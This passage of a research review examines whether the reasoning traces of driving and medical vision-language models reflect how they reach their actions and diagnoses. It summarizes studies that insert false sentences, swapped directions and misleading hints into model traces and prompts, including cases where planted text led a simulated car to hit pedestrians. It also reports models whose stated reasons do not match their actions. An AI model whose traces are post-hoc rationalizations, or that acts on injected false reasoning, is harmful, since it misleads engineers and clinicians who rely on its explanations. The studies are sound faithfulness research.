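The percentages in these studies vary too much with the model, the cue and the question, even within text, to carry over to models that read X-rays or steer cars. The effect of difficulty is more likely to carry over, because its cause isn't specific to text. If a model can answer a question immediately, as it probably can when asked whether a heart is enlarged, its answer should depend only weakly on the trace. Answers that combine several findings or rely on measurements may depend on it more.

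Images also add a step that most text puzzles lack. The numbers in a sum are already text, so a model can copy them into its trace, but a vision-language model must first put the image into words, and may do so wrongly. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a road sign while the model writes in its trace that there are no obstacles, so engineers would look for the wrong fault. Finding such an error requires a test that changes the image.

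Training can also have different effects on models that process images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested vision-language models throughout reinforcement learning, with and without misleading captions. Faithfulness generally fell during training, even without the captions, whereas Chua and Evans had linked similar rewards to better disclosure in text. However, the two studies measured different things. The vision study used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning was consistent with the answer, and did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer would change.

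## Tests on driving models

Song and colleagues found that swapping the driving decisions in a model's traces barely changed its average scores, but they had trained that model themselves. In 2026, four other groups tested models that developers had already released.

The models connect text and path in different ways. AutoVLA writes its trace and then its path as one sequence of tokens. ORION answers three rounds of questions, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, and a planner then produces the path from the language model's internal state. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence, and a separate decoder generates the path from internal representations of both the images and the sentence. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of driving models, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call post-hoc rationalization the core risk of text that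 describes a scene, because a separate planner or decoder may have produced the action.

### How far an edit moves the path

Manalu and colleagues gave each model an edited version of its own trace, kept the images and other inputs the same, and had it plan a new path. A path $a$ is a list of points $w_1, \dots, w_H$ that the car should reach at set times. The distance between two paths is the average gap between matching points:

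$$D(a, a') = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert w_t - w'_t \rVert.$$

They then subtract the distance that a paraphrase causes, so for an edit $T$ the effect is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}}),$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the unedited trace, $a_T$ the path after the edit and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase.

One edit swaps left and right in the sentence "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." Suppose the path has four points and the edit moves them by 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 meters, an average of 0.8. If a paraphrase moves them by 0.15 meters on average, the changed meaning accounts for the remaining 0.65 meters. Blanking the cameras moves Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 meters on average, so the changed meaning would have about 20% of that effect.

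The table gives average results as percentages of each model's camera effect. Manalu and colleagues used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three runs of each.

| Model and dataset | Delete the text | Replace it with dots | Rewrite the decision | Negate the decision | Insert another scene's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
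| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with dots had 15.65% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning had 3.26%. Manalu and colleagues conclude that for these models, having some text matters more than its driving content.

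The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In AutoVLA, the edits to the decision changed only the part of the trace that justifies the action, so the rest could still support the original plan. In ORION, the edits changed the justification that follows the recommended action but not the recommendation. Rewriting AutoVLA's decision also moved its path by 8% to 10% of the camera effect, so the meaning of the text has some influence on the path.

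Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes of meaning moved its path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the sentence moved it hardly more than a paraphrase did. The rewritten decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 meters more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a good deal on a road. If the model needed its trace to plan, deleting the sentence should have had a clear effect too. Alpamayo-1.5 seems able to plan from the images alone, but a sentence with a different meaning still shifts the plan.

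### ORION slows down for scrambled text

In Uber's *VLADriveBench* tests, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced all of ORION's answers, including the recommended action. They ran the model on an empty street with a green light in CARLA, the driving simulator that produced its training data. Before trying other text, they reinserted the model's own text using the same procedure and confirmed that the path barely changed.

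They then repeated one replacement text at every step of a drive:

| Text given to ORION | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Its own | 6.45 |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so slow down and stop | 8.17 |
| The traffic light is red, so slow down and stop | 8.18 |
| A text ORION had written just before it braked | 5.43 |
| The same text with its words shuffled | 5.41 |
| The word "depicts", 150 times | 3.53 |

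ORION sped up when given text with an instruction to stop. It slowed down when given text with a recommendation to keep its speed, and slowed just as much when that text was shuffled. ORION used the word "depicts" in every description of this street, and its planned path generally became shorter as the researchers repeated the word more often.

ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but through learned associations with the text's words and length that no reader could guess. The unedited text still looked faithful, because when ORION was moving at 2 to 4 meters per second and its text called for acceleration, its plan agreed with the text 96.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this agreement to the images, which influence both the text and the plan.

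### Alpamayo-1.5 responds to what the text says

On the same street, Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane," although there was no such car. The sentence shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 meters, and a similar sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 meters. A sentence telling the model to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 meters. When the researchers repeated the sentence about the stationary car throughout a drive, the small changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle the model was driving had traveled 20.1 meters less than usual.

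On a second route, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the instruction to accelerate replaced its text, it finished the route every time.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a driving model can act on the meaning of its trace. The size of the effect is less certain. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the models to rely more on text when they see unfamiliar simulated images, so they treat their measurements as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues also found an effect on PhysicalAI-AV's real-world footage, which is evidence that it occurs outside a simulator too.

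### Alpamayo-R1 compared with Alpamayo-1.5

The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but the released Alpamayo-R1 had only imitation training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. They are the closest these studies come to a comparison between imitating traces alone and imitating them with further training.

The text has less influence in Alpamayo-R1. Rewriting its decision moved its path by 14.9% of the camera effect, but the other two changes of meaning had an effect of about 3% or less. In the simulator, the sentences about a pedestrian and a stopped car shortened its planned distance by only 0.04 and 0.07 meters. Nguyen and colleagues describe its responses as three to five times weaker than Alpamayo-1.5's. (Their printed averages for these two sentences differ by more, roughly six to eight times.)

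They credit reinforcement learning, which is plausible because part of the reward was for agreement between text and path. Manalu and colleagues say that the models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data. Any of these differences could have made the text more influential.

The further training didn't make statements about moving left or right more accurate. Manalu and colleagues took unedited traces containing a commitment to move left or right and checked on which side the planned path ended. The path ended on the stated side in 59 of 121 cases for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, both slightly under half. In Alpamayo-1.5, paths described as going left and right ended 0.01 meters apart at the median. For AutoVLA on DriveLM, the path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202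 cases, and left and right paths ended 7.06 meters apart.

These figures are consistent with the editing results. The distance measure records how far an edit moves a path but not in which direction, so a path can move without following the new text. AutoVLA's high agreement between text and path doesn't show that the text controls the path, because the navigation instruction can determine both.

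Alpamayo's low agreement also depends partly on how the researchers measured direction. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on checking paths against reasoning while a car is driving, notes that traces often describe movement relative to the scene, while paths are raw coordinates. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend may still finish to the right of where it was heading. Errors like this could hide some real agreement, but probably not enough to explain a result no better than chance.

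### Contradictory reasons with nearly the same path

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. They call its reasoning "functionally decorative" and say that the part of the model that plans the path never reads it. In one scene, in which a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, they replaced the model's trace with five invented ones that called for caution near a pedestrian, an emergency stop at a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five planned paths looked almost the same.

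The researchers also ran the test on three other models. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, also kept to nearly the same path when it had the camera images, but its paths spread apart without them. The other two, both general-purpose models, produced unusable paths without images.

Chembu and colleagues' results conflict with Manalu and colleagues' less than they seem to. Chembu and colleagues judged the paths from plots and give no distances. In the other studies, changing the text moved Alpamayo-1.5's planned path by around half a meter, which is easy to miss on a plot of a path tens of meters long. Such a change becomes obvious only when the car keeps acting on the edited text, as it did in the simulator. Two of the five invented traces also called for turns, and Alpamayo-1.5's statements about left and right have almost no connection with its direction. Chembu and colleagues also tested only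 one scene, which isn't enough to show that the text never matters.

It is harder to explain why Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's past motion, leaving the text as the only information about the scene. The decoder may behave erratically without its usual inputs, or the invented text may not have reached it. Manalu and colleagues checked their procedure by putting a model's own text back in, as did Nguyen and colleagues, but Chembu and colleagues describe no such check for this experiment.

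The results of their larger test were also less absolute. They asked models to plan under a changed premise, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and compared the new plan with the original. Across 1,000 cases, Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% and ORION's in 98.7%. Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path appropriately in only 16.8%. However, they put the premise in the question instead of the trace and had Alpamayo-1.5 write out its path as text, so the result is weak evidence of how the model's usual decoder responds to the model's own reasoning.

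The two studies that measured distances deserve more weight. They indicate that Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its driving to a limited extent, more clearly for speed than for steering.

### When the stated action is better

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated reasoning with their actions in unusual situations. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded in Germany, with roadworks, accidents, snow, night driving and fast overtaking. They argue that ordinary driving is a poor test because almost any reasoning trace is consistent with a car staying in its lane.

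Wagner and colleagues used a small language model to sort each trace into standard actions, such as "decelerate slightly" or "steer to the left". Each scene got one speed action and one steering action for the first three seconds, and another pair for the last two. They then checked whether the planned path matched all four. They also used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the stated actions into a second path. For each of the ten models, the table shows how often the planned path matched all four actions, and scores out of 10 for both paths.

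| Model | All four actions match | Score of the model's own path | Score of a path built from the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
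| Alpamayo-1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Requiring all four actions to match is strict. On average, 61% of Alpamayo-1.5's individual actions matched, and four independent actions at that rate would all match only about 14% of the time. Its one-sentence traces may also omit steering or not separate the first three seconds from the last two, in which case the scoring would cause some of the mismatches.

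For eight of the ten models, the stated actions gave a better path than the model's own. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason well enough but don't follow what they write. However, part of the improvement may come from better path drawing rather than better decisions, because the researchers had tuned the motion model on expert driving from the same dataset. It could turn an ordinary instruction into a smooth, realistic path, while AutoVLA, for example, had to plan on unfamiliar roads without further training.

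If the stated action is better, these traces aren't rationalizations in the usual sense, because a rationalization fits the action it explains. The two Alpamayo models look more like the familiar case of a capable system whose traces describe its actions poorly, because they were the best planners in the test and following their stated actions made them perform worse.

Wagner and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the four driving-specific models. Scores rose slightly for Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and fell slightly for OneVL. When the researchers added randomness while the two Alpamayo models wrote their traces, which made the traces nonsensical, the models' paths got only moderately worse. This agrees with the finding that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text has little effect. AutoVLA's path moved when Manalu and colleagues deleted its text, but a path can move without becoming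 better or worse on average.

OneVL shows most clearly why agreement between a model's text and its path shouldn't be treated as evidence of faithfulness. It plans its path from internal tokens that it produces before the text, and an auxiliary decoder then writes the text, so the text can't affect the path. Yet its text and path fully agreed more often than those of any other driving-specific model in the test.

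In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) had people evaluate a leading driving model and found that better reasoning did not consistently come with a better path.

### Erasing an object from the road

To test whether the text follows the images, Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had given as reasons for their actions. They used image-editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, and excluded scenes in which traces of the object remained. That left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

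In the edited scenes, none of the new traces treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the stated reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the paths didn't always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original trace described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the new trace described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no count.

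A trace can therefore describe the road accurately and still be wrong about why the car took the path it did. An engineer could use it to learn that the model had detected the truck, but not whether the truck had changed the car's path.

### Should a car follow an edited sentence?

A defender of these models can reply that a safe car should ignore a false sentence. If the trace describes a clear road but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake. A model might use its trace when it fits the scene and ignore it when an experimenter has corrupted it. A small response to edits would then be a sign of good design.

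Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in a simulator and kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it had stopped for every obstacle. They describe a tradeoff in which a close link between text and action makes the text a better explanation of what the model does but lets errors in the text cause accidents.

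The reply is right that resistance to edits alone doesn't prove rationalization. It applies best to results like those of Chembu and colleagues, whose invented red light contradicted a green light in plain view. It applies less well to ORION, which ignored a warning about a pedestrian but slowed down in response to a repeated word. It also can't explain why Alpamayo-1.5 failed to go the way described in its own, unedited text.

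The reply is also a better defense of the car's safety than of its explanations. If the images determine the path whenever they conflict with the text, a passenger reading the text can't tell whether it affected the path in a given case. A fairer test would edit the text in ways the images don't contradict. For example, a car can often pass a stopped truck safely on either side, so if an edit changes the side chosen in the text, a model that uses its text should follow the edit.

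### Where the models' traces came from

None of the four studies separates traces based on human narration from traces written by other models. AutoVLA learned from traces that another model wrote with the true action as a hint, and the Alpamayo models learned from NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels. ORION learned from simulated drives paired with text, but neither Manalu and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues say who or what wrote that text. Wagner and colleagues tested general-purpose models that had no special training in driving and wrote their traces in response to a prompt.

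KITScenes LongTail contains human explanations. Researchers who work on self-driving cars watched each scene and gave their reasons, usually aloud, in English, Spanish or Chinese. They first answered an open question about what they noticed, then explained the steering and speed of a path that an expert had driven. Most of this material is therefore answer-conditioned, like the BDD-X narrations, even though people spoke it. Wagner and colleagues ran all their models without training them on it.

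Comparing the tested models can't show whether human narration makes a path depend more or less on the text, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and the way text reaches the planner. Someone would have to train the same model on each kind of trace and then make the same edits to the text in both versions.

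## Tests on medical imaging models

Sharma and colleagues made part of the comparison that the driving studies lack. They altered the chest X-rays given to models they had trained on CheXthought and checked whether the stated findings changed too. Other researchers have changed the prompt or the model's own reasoning, but in models that were trained differently.

### X-rays left out or blacked out

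Sharma and colleagues first asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step, without giving them an X-ray. Two were the versions of Qwen3-VL trained on think-aloud records, one with cursor coordinates and one without. The others were their base model and MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google. All four reported disease every time.

A detailed trace is therefore no evidence that a model used an image. General-purpose models also respond as if they had seen images they were never given. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from a set of visual questions, and most of the leading models still answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. But a model that invents an image when it has none may still use a real one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had only hypothesized that models also invent image content when an image is present. The CheXthought results count against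 the strongest form of that hypothesis. With real X-rays, the base model usually reported no disease, so the image must have affected what it wrote.

In a more informative test, Sharma and colleagues took 300 X-rays, blacked out the region that would show each abnormality, and counted how often a model still reported it. The table gives four of the seven findings and the overall rates.

| Finding in the blacked-out region | Trained on think-aloud records with coordinates | Trained on think-aloud records | Base model | MedGemma 1.5 |
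|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 20% | 10% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0% | 0% | 41.6% | 75.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0% | 10% | 2.6% | 71.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 0% | 20% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Overall | 4% | 6% | 19.6% | 47.4% |

A model that reports a collapsed lung when the relevant region is missing from the image must be relying on something else, such as a chest tube elsewhere in the image or how often reports mention the condition. MedGemma did this often. The two trained models did it rarely (4% and 6%), and the difference between them could easily be chance.

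The rates for single findings probably come from few images, since nearly all of MedGemma's are multiples of one seventh and all of the trained models' are multiples of one tenth. Sharma and colleagues do not describe a control in which they blacked out an unrelated region, so some findings may have disappeared because any large black patch disrupts a model. The base model's 41.6% rate for collapsed lung is odd, because the model detected none of the collapsed lungs in the NIH and MIMIC test images. Either the researchers counted only images in which the model had already reported a collapse, or the black patch prompted the diagnosis.

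### The missing versions

Sharma and colleagues conclude that models trained without chains of thought and cursor data are more likely to keep reporting findings they can't see. They compared their model with the base model, which had none of their X-ray training, and with MedGemma, which differs in architecture and data. They didn't report results for the version trained on radiology reports, although the training text was the only difference between it and the version trained on speech.

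Including the version trained on reports would have separated two explanations. If its rate had also fallen to about 5%, the improvement would be due to practice at naming abnormalities in X-rays, whether from speech or reports. If its rate had stayed near 20%, that would be good evidence that recorded speech ties a model's findings to the image more closely than reports do. Also missing is the version trained on GPT 5.2's traces, which often put findings in the wrong place. Its rate would have indicated whether such errors weaken the link to the image.

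Even a complete table would not show whether the diagnosis depends on the reasoning trace, because blacking out a region of the image can remove a finding from both even when neither depends on the other.

### Degraded and reordered X-rays

Sharma and colleagues also blurred the 300 images or reduced their resolution, then checked whether the models mentioned the poor quality. The base model and both trained versions reported it for every blurred image, while MedGemma did so for 20%. For low-resolution images, the rate was 62% for the base model, 30% for the version trained on speech, and 90% for the version with coordinates. Surprisingly, training on speech roughly halved the rate, even though the radiologists had to comment on image quality in every recording. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model reported poor quality in the original images.

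In another test, the researchers gave two models a series of X-rays from the same patient in correct, reversed or shuffled order. Reversing the order makes an improvement look like a deterioration, so a model that predicts improvement by default will make mistakes.

| Order of the X-rays | Trained on think-aloud records with coordinates | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 59% |
| Shuffled | 80% | 43% |
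| Reversed | 87% | 24% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 cases in which the model described the change correctly. Models that learn from reports often write "unchanged" after seeing only one image, so it matters that a model given the earlier images can compare them. However, if nothing changed, "stable" is the right answer whatever order the images are in, and most comparisons in CheXthought describe stable findings. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many of the test series contained a real change.

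### Clues and hints in the prompt

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge outside influences when they answer questions about chest X-rays. According to Bhowal and Mahanta's *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), Moll and colleagues added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. They also scored whether the explanation was clinically sound and whether its confidence was justified, and four radiologists helped validate the scoring.

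They found that cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. In a hospital, such cues arise without anyone planting them. For example, a referring doctor may write "suspected pneumonia", and a trace that lists only features of the image may conceal the effect of that opinion. However, the test measures whether the trace discloses a cue's influence, not whether the answer depends on the trace.

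*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar preference for text by pairing patients' clinical notes with the wrong images. Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of the mismatches, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Text can also push a model towards the right answer. Sharma and colleagues converted radiologists' cursor paths into text and added them to the prompt, without retraining the model or changing the image. On images where the base model had found none of the real abnormalities, it detected 70% of them when given paths that stayed in a small central area, compared with 12% when given random positions. On normal images where it had reported false findings, it stopped reporting them in 83% of cases with the same central paths, compared with 21% with random positions.

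The experiment shows that a text hint can greatly change the model's findings, but not that the model examined the places in the hint. The paths may have taught the model where to look, but narrow paths worked best overall, even though the radiologists who searched narrowly had agreed with the original reports least often. If a path came from someone who had read the same image, it might also have revealed the location of an abnormality. Sharma and colleagues don't say whether it did.

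### One changed detail

Bhowal and Mahanta tested LLaVA-Med and a version of MedGemma by editing the models' own reasoning. The questions came from VQA-RAD, a set that clinicians wrote about X-rays and other scans. Each model answered 1,000 questions, and the main results are based on about half of these, which were mostly yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o-mini then changed exactly one clinical detail in each reasoning trace and stated the answer that the edited trace implied.

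One of LLaVA-Med's traces, for example, describes the heart's outline as enlarged. If an edit changes "enlarged" to "normal", the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" should change from yes to no. Bhowal and Mahanta used only edits that implied a different answer, and counted how often the model gave that answer.

They presented each edit in two ways. In one, they put the edited text in the prompt under the heading "Evidence" and told the model to base its answer on that text alone. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would go, marked the reasoning as finished, and let the model write only the answer. LLaVA-Med followed 33.3% of the edits presented as evidence and 73.5% of those presented as its own reasoning. MedGemma followed 55.9% and 61.6%, respectively.

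They also varied the instruction, the stated source and the image. The table gives the share of answers that changed. For LLaVA-Med, this is slightly higher than the share that followed the edit, because a few answers changed to something else.

| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase, as evidence | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| The edit, as evidence to rely on alone | 36.3% | 55.9% |
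| The same, with a plain gray image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| The edit, as evidence, with no instruction to rely on it | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| The edit, labeled a senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| The edit, labeled the model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| The edit, in place of the model's own reasoning | 76.2% | 61.6% |

The low rates for paraphrases show that the models were responding to the changed detail and not merely to new wording.

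### Why the presentation matters

A model can reject text labeled "Evidence" as another person's claim. When the same text appears in the model's own reasoning, the model has to continue from it, and language models learn to write continuations that agree with what comes before. Placing the text in LLaVA-Med's reasoning increased the changes, but labeling it as the model's own reduced them to 18.4%. The label made almost no difference for MedGemma.

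Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that placing the edit in the model's reasoning is the stronger test, and that presenting it as evidence gives only a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters. Both models changed in the predicted direction, but MedGemma's difference is small (4.9 points on the same questions, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3).

The 73.5% is less impressive than it sounds because LLaVA-Med's traces average only 10.7 words, so many do little more than restate the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the trace is "the heart appears enlarged", changing the trace amounts to changing the answer. LLaVA-Med also didn't follow the requested format, so the researchers had to separate its justification from its answer and then make it reason in an order it didn't use on its own.

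The results for different kinds of edit support this doubt. When the edited text was put in place of the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of the edits that changed whether something was present, which come closest to stating a yes or no, but only 17.2% of those that swapped left and right. MedGemma followed 74.3% of the presence edits and 47.4% of the left-right edits. The left-right figures come from 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but Alpamayo-1.5 had a similar weakness. A mismatch between the side in the reasoning and the side in the answer could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body.

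Removing the reasoning altogether is a cruder test. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that asking both general-purpose and medical models to reason step by step often made them less accurate on medical image questions than asking for the answer alone. The instruction to reason evidently changed some of their answers.

### Following the text without using the image

For a trace to explain a diagnosis, the image has to influence the text and the text has to influence the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta tested only whether the text influenced the answer. They had built a way to check whether the image supported each trace, but left it out of this study. Suppose a model writes "the heart is enlarged" whenever someone asks about heart size, because that was the usual answer in its training data. Its answer could change to match every edit to the trace even if the image had contributed nothing.

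A model that follows edited reasoning may also be disregarding the image. MedGemma answered 71.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly when given its original reasoning as evidence, and 47.6% when given the edited version. The scan did reduce the effect of the edits somewhat, since the model changed its answers more often when given a gray image instead.

Replacing the scan affected LLaVA-Med much less than MedGemma. With no scan and with text that contradicted its earlier answer, LLaVA-Med still gave that answer about 61% of the time. Neither the image nor the text can account for this, so the most likely source is the question itself, perhaps combined with a general preference for "yes" or "no". LLaVA-Med's accuracy of only 57.2% on yes-or-no questions fits that explanation. Bhowal and Mahanta interpret the smaller effect of replacing the scan as a sign that LLaVA-Med's answers depend more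 on the image than MedGemma's do, but these figures suggest otherwise.

Bhowal and Mahanta didn't test ChestX-Reasoner, NV-Reason-CXR or the CheXthought models, so their results can't show whether training on reports or recorded speech makes a medical model's answers depend more on its reasoning.

### What radiologists' ratings measure

For CheXthought, three radiologists rated traces for 300 X-rays without knowing who or what had written them. One criterion was "causal support", but a trace could get a top score on it without showing how the model reached its answer. The instructions' example of a top score is a trace that infers the absence of fluid from sharp angles at the base of the lungs, and that inference is medically sound whether or not the model made it.

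The table shows how these ratings and those for locating findings differed between normal and abnormal X-rays, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the traces | Causal support, normal | Causal support, abnormal | Location, normal | Location, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 4.80 | 4.87 | 4.78 | 4.97 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.20 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 3.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.10 | 4.38 | 4.07 | 2.96 |
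| MedGemma 1.5 | 3.89 | 4.07 | 4.03 | 4.62 |

When there was disease, GPT 5.2 and Claude argued for their findings more convincingly but located them less accurately.

MedGemma scored highest of the three models for location, but it still reported nearly half of the findings after Sharma and colleagues blacked out the relevant regions. It may be writing the location where an abnormality usually appears, without relying on the pixels there. There is similar reason for caution with the untrained Qwen model, which scored 4.29 for causal support on the MIMIC images but got only 1.3% of the abnormal ones right.

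The ratings for factuality and location are useful because they measure whether the trace describes the image accurately. The ratings for causal support measure how well the argument holds together, which is closer to plausibility, and none of the ratings measures faithfulness.

### NVIDIA's reader study

Myronenko and colleagues write that the traces of their model, NV-Reason-CXR, "reveal why a conclusion was reached". To test how useful the traces were, they had two experienced radiologists read ten X-rays, eight of them abnormal. The radiologists read each X-ray first without help, then with a list of the model's findings, and finally with its full reasoning and a structured report that they could copy and edit.

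The radiologists largely agreed that the reasoning described the main observations correctly (4.5 out of 5) and avoided unsupported statements (4.7). They were less sure that it included anything they had missed (3.8), though one of them noticed a displaced windpipe because of it. For abnormal X-rays, reporting time fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes with the full reasoning.

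The radiologists were reading the same X-ray for the third time when they saw the reasoning. They also had a ready-made report only in that condition, which could explain much of the time saved even if nobody read the reasoning. Myronenko and colleagues didn't measure whether the final diagnoses became more accurate. The radiologists reported feeling more confident with the reasoning, including when it only confirmed what they already thought, but confidence helps only if the model is right. The study is weak evidence that the reasoning traces are useful and plausible, and no evidence that they reveal the model's reasons.

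### Step-by-step explanations in a larger trial

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. Some had no help, and others received GPT-4 output in the form of a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only the diagnosis.

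Part of the second difference may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out steps and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where its output was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the steps had no significant effect. However, the format was least likely to matter in these cases, and the steps still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

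Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's mistakes. The steps do seem to have helped compared with the list of five diagnoses, since radiologists followed 80.0% of wrong advice when it came in a list with faulty justifications and 30.4% when it came with faulty steps. But radiologists who saw only a wrong diagnosis, with at most a brief and faulty explanation, followed it about as often (30.6%) as those who saw the steps. The list may have narrowed radiologists' thinking, in which case the steps only avoided that harm.

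Errors in the steps also made little difference. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was not. They evidently judged the diagnosis more than the argument for it. The trial measures how useful the explanations are, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

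Explanations may influence people more when they can't judge the diagnosis themselves. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care doctors, used an AI model that assessed skin conditions and explained its assessments in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the model whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

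### Explanations of a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation can protect clinicians from a model that uses the wrong evidence. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models.

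| Help from the model | Change in clinicians' accuracy, from 73.0% without help |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true benefit could be zero or fairly large.

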